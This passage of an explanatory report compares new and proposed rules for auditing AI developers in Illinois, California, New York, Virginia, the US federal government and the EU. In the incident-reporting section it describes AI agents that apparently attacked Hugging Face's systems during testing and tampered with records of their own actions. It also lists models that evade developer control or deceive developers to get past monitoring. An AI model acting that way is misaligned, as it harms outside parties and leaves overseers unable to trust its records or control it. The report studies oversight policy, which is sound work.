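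Under a narrow reading, an auditor might examine a medical answer that ChatGPT based on a web search but not its answer to the same question without search. Search changed ChatGPT's accuracy in the tests of its website and API, so findings about one kind of answer may not hold for the other.

OpenAI will also have to give approved researchers access to internal data, and let other researchers access data that is public on ChatGPT's interface. This could help outsiders who currently depend on OpenAI's permission, but the right to internal data covers only research on systemic risks.

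### Which lessons apply to language models

New York's trouble with missing audits could easily recur with chatbots. If a software firm can decide for itself whether its chatbot is "high-risk" or "substantially assists" a decision, the public won't be able to tell what a missing report means. Europe's list works well for a few dozen huge services, but it would be much harder to keep one for every firm that builds a product on someone else's model. A public register of the products that need an audit would still help.

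The split between employers and vendors would also recur, and would probably be worse. An employer that builds a recruitment assistant on a commercial language model cannot give its auditor the model's weights or training data. If the law placed every duty on the employer, the auditor would have to request them from a developer that has few obligations to the employer.

The impact ratio depends on a narrow task. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank 200 applicants, an auditor can count how many from each group reach the shortlist, and Local Law 144 may well apply. If the chatbot only summarises each application, the law arguably doesn't apply, because there is no score or ranking. The summaries could still describe women's experience less favourably, but the auditor would need another way to measure that. Pooling data from several employers would also be less informative, because they may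 give the same model very different instructions.

The European audits are a closer model for general-purpose chatbots because they can cover many kinds of harm. But auditors said the least about the broadest risks, for which the law gave them no agreed measure. New York's auditors had an exact formula, but they could still satisfy the law with random scores. To avoid both problems, a law on chatbots would have to specify the evidence an auditor needs for each important use and let a regulator reject any audit that lacks it.

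## The 2026 audit rules for frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Two months later California passed rules for AI auditors but did not require any developer to hire one, and Virginia ordered a study. Six large companies promised the White House they would hire auditors by the end of the year. The European Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself.

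The first Illinois audits will not start until 2028, so the wording of the law is the best evidence of how they will work.

### Illinois: an audit against the company's own framework

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the previous year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

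From 2028, each of these large developers must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

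Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has met these duties and others in the same section of the Act, such as publishing a report on each new model. This is a governance audit in the three-part plan's terms. The auditor can look at the developer's test results but does not have to test the model.

Suppose a company's framework says it will add filters to any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test, what the model scored and whether the filters are in place. If the model scored 58 percent and has no filters, the company has complied, even if most biologists would have set the threshold at 40. The company could also raise the threshold to 70, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

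The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Illinois is the first US state to require an outsider to check whether a company did what it promised, but the company still writes most of the promises. Google's privacy assessments for the Federal Trade Commission had the same weakness, because they measured Google against its own goals.

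The Act also limits the audit to one of its sections. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them, except where the company's framework also covers them.

### Who audits in Illinois, and what they can see

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards of this kind, but nobody has settled equivalent ones for frontier AI.

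The developer pays the auditor, so this is a second-party audit under the contract test. Payment must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, with which it has other business ties.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require them to read these materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention running the model or inspecting its weights. An auditor could argue that checking a safeguard requires trying it, but a company could reply that the audit concerns its compliance and that records are enough.

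The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do the job;
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the methods and the kind of information reviewed.

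This list is good and includes details that Staufer and colleagues found missing from most evaluation reports. The assessment of controls could also expose faults that model tests miss, such as unrecorded waivers of failed safety tests.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

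The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the Act gives them no express right to the full one. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. Access to the full report could matter a lot, since METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted.

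### What happens after a bad audit

A developer in Illinois does not have to carry out the auditor's recommendations or reply to them, and a bad report does not stop it from releasing a model. Platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act do have to respond to their auditors' recommendations.

A company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. If an auditor reports that the company released a model without the promised filters, the attorney general could use the report as evidence.

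The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.002 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company may worry more about the embarrassment of a published failure than about the fine.

The Act avoids one of the worst problems with New York City's hiring law, under which nobody could tell which employers needed an audit. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. If a listed developer has no audit report on its website after the deadline, the public will know something is wrong. A developer that fails to file the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

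The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents from retaliation when they report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but its list of protected recipients does not include the auditor. According to LegiScan's summary, SB 315 also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosures of violations, which may help some employees. But after OpenAI's dispute with three fired researchers over their dealings with METR, an engineer might want clearer protection before talking to an auditor.

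### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) that, of the three laws, only the Illinois one requires an audit.

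The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. According to the Governor of California (2025), developers and members of the public can report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Developers have 15 days to report an incident under California's law, and 72 hours under New York's and Illinois's.

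An audit can find a broken procedure before it causes harm, while a government receives an incident report only after something has gone wrong. Incident reports are faster, however. If a model escapes its developer's control in February and injures someone, the state should hear about it within days, but a yearly audit might not cover the event until the following winter.

Both kinds of law depend heavily on definitions. In Illinois, an event is a "critical safety incident" only if one of these things happens:

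- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

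California uses the same four categories, which help explain why SB 53 might not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during testing. An attack on computers fits the first or third category only if somebody gets hurt. It would be hard to fit into the second without mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth condition is harder to decide, because the agents tampered with records of their own actions, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception. But the tampering would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is a judgement the developer makes first. A well-documented attack by AI agents on an outside company might therefore require no report.

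An Illinois-style framework audit might still have examined such an attack. If OpenAI's framework promised to keep agents inside their test environment, the auditor would have to ask why that failed.

### Rules for auditors in California

California approached the problem from the other end and regulated the auditors. The governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026.

The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates the status of *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for AI auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or withdrawing it. Grounds for losing it will include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

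The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

The statute explicitly states that no developer has to use an IVO or undergo an audit. Developers may still want an audit because they could show a good report to the court if someone sues over harm from an AI system. In such a case, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

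An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and another for companies that substantially exceed them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law includes neither the commission nor the second set of standards.

IVOs will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods, their funding and any changes to their governance. These reports do not have to include findings about particular companies, so the public may not learn from them whether any model an IVO examined was safe.

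The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. The law's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

The definition excludes a lot of useful work. An academic who tests a chatbot on their own initiative would not need to register, because the law covers only people who assess AI systems on someone else's behalf. METR probably would not need to register to measure how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, since that question does not concern compliance with state law. Costanza-Chock and colleagues had warned against accreditation that shuts out journalists and community groups, and this definition would mostly not exclude them from auditing.

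Registered auditors have to follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- They may not audit systems or procedures that they materially designed, built or ran.
- They may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months.
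- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.

An earlier version would also have required auditors to wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the audited company. The final text drops this, so an auditor could start work there the day after signing the report, and one who hopes for a job offer has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor must give the company a report that covers the results, suggested remedies where appropriate, and the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. Reporting these gaps is useful because a clean result means much less if the company withheld its logs. But the law does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone else, or the company to publish it.

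AB 1405 is like a licensing law in that unregistered firms cannot sell covered audits, but applicants do not have to pass an exam or prove their competence before registering. They give the state their business details, certifications and working methods, which the state publishes with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two California laws as establishing a licensing process. The coalition is not a neutral observer, since it helped to shape some of the new state laws and testified for the California bills.

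Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the state agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants satisfy the law's independence rules by following their profession's own standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants two overlapping sets of rules. It may also give large accounting firms an advantage in a new market, similar to the one they had in the first audits of European platforms.

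### A study in Virginia

Virginia has not decided whether to regulate AI auditors. HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) directs a legislative commission on technology to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what it would do. The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and how much a framework would cost. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

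The commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework, so the Transparency Coalition overstates the act when it says that the act requires the commission to recommend legislation for licensing auditors. Fathom (2026), which promotes IVOs, also presents the act as a milestone and reports that it passed by 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, but those votes were for a study. The state set aside $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's budget amendment *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

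Virginia's study covers a wider range of harms than the Illinois law. It concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, with no minimum of 50 victims. It could cover a chatbot that gave one person dangerous medical advice.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Six companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments but no dates. In December, the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan lists the deadlines:

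| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for introducing technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic company standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | January 2027 |

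The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and keep its promise even if the audit took three years. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who can conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company might commission a demanding audit and another a superficial one, and both would have kept the commitment. Desai also warns that a firm could test only a few controls, issue a favourable report and leave customers thinking it had approved the whole system.

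Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, and would probably gain business if the government required accredited assessors. The criticism is still sound, because New York City's hiring law had a formula and a rule on independence, and some auditors working under it still used random numbers as applicants' scores. The accord has neither, so it gives companies even more discretion over their audits.

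The accord does have the advantage of starting sooner than the state laws. If the six companies publish their auditors' findings, the public could have some results a year before the first Illinois audit. The companies could also use the accord to test methods that later become standard.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in September 2026, would require independent audits of the largest AI companies nationwide. That month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expressed support for the audit proposal at a meeting with members of Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. According to the article, OpenAI supports parts of the bill, which is slightly narrower support than the headline suggests.

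SB 315 also lets Illinois designate a federal law as a substitute for its own if the federal rules on incidents and audits are at least substantially equivalent. Developers that declare they will follow the federal law, and then do so, count as complying with the state law. This would save companies from undergoing two similar audits. It also gives Congress a reason to match the Illinois requirements, since a weaker federal audit would not qualify.

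### Europe: the regulator can test the model

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, test them against hostile users, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

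The Act does not require companies to use outside evaluators. Companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators in good time and could not find any. In the second case, it has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

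The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the promise because a company that offers poor pay or terms may get no suitable applicants.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

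Cooley groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that mostly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. That describes the developers' duties fairly, but the Commission's powers go considerably further than anything in the US state laws, because a company that refuses access or keeps selling an unsafe model can face serious consequences. The Commission chooses when to use these powers, whereas an Illinois audit will take place every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

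### The measures compared

| Measure | Outside check | What the auditor checks against | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028, by an auditor the developer hires | The developer's own framework and the Act's disclosure duties | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million each |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None required | No audit; developers publish frameworks and report incidents | Civil penalties |
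| California SB 813 | Optional, by a state-designated IVO | Criteria due by 2028 | The IVO can lose its status |
| California AB 1405 | Optional, but auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029 | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The auditor can lose its registration |
| Virginia HB 797 | None; a study of a possible framework | Not decided | None |
| White House accord | An auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | The company's own safety controls | No legal penalty |
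| FRONTIER Act | Would require audits of the largest companies | Depends on the final bill | Depends on the final bill |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Outside evaluators for companies that sign the code; the Commission can also evaluate models | Duties in the Act and commitments in the code | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale or withdrawal |

### Whom the audits would protect

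The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, supports careful outside assessment but thinks it is easy to design badly. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poor system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's hiring law as probably too narrow in scope to change what employers did. The new measures have mixed success in avoiding these failures.

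Illinois covers sources of risk fairly well. The framework it requires must address dangers from models that a company uses internally, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of those dangers, normally every three months. This matters because some of the most worrying incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, happened before the models were released. An audit can still miss a danger that the framework describes badly.

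The laws cover everyday harms much less well. If a chatbot writes weaker résumés for women, or gives bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time, no audit under SB 315 has to examine it. These audits also don't have to cover the biases that Shieh and Monroe-White found missing from companies' self-audits. The European duties are wider in principle, but they also concentrate on large-scale risks.

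SB 813's rule on evidence in lawsuits could either protect companies or hurt them. An injured person might use a critical audit to show that a developer knew about a danger, while a developer might use a favourable one to show that it took care. The court would have to read the audit's scope closely, because the auditor may never have looked at the fault that caused the injury.

Assessment is also difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that researchers still struggle to build tests that measure what they are supposed to, that it is hard to predict how people will use a model, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Outside assessors may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's staff and may notice different problems, but they face the same technical limits.

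### Cost, security and a shortage of auditors

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, submitted a letter of concern about the 2025 version of AB 1405, noting that AI auditing was still developing and audits were costly. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records the letter but lists no formal opposition to that version.

The Illinois law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from audits, so cost is a weak objection to it. Even a $5 million audit would cost a covered company less than 1 percent of its revenue. Desai makes the better point that smaller developers might be unable to afford an assessment if customers began to expect one from every developer.

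Registration fees may deter small auditors more than large ones. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the Government Operations Agency's estimate that running the 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law allows the agency to set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were still $5 million and 50 auditors split it equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a university group or small non-profit might decide not to register. The agency could set lower fees, and the final scheme may cost less.

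Security is a stronger objection, because an auditor with good access could leak a company's secrets or lose them to hackers. Illinois deals with this by letting developers control how auditors handle confidential material, but these precautions could interfere with the audit. A registered auditor in California must keep the documents that support its findings for at least ten years, while a developer in Illinois can forbid an auditor to copy or keep them. A company that wanted one audit to serve both states would need an agreement about who stores the evidence and who can see it later.

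The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Many of the experts work at the companies that need auditing, and METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. California's 12-month rule applies only to a person's former employer, so an engineer who left OpenAI last month could audit Anthropic. That keeps more experts available, though they may bring their old employer's assumptions or a grudge against a competitor.

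The six companies that signed the accord have to choose their auditors by 31 December 2026. California does not have to publish its criteria for IVOs until a year later, and its register may not open until 2029.
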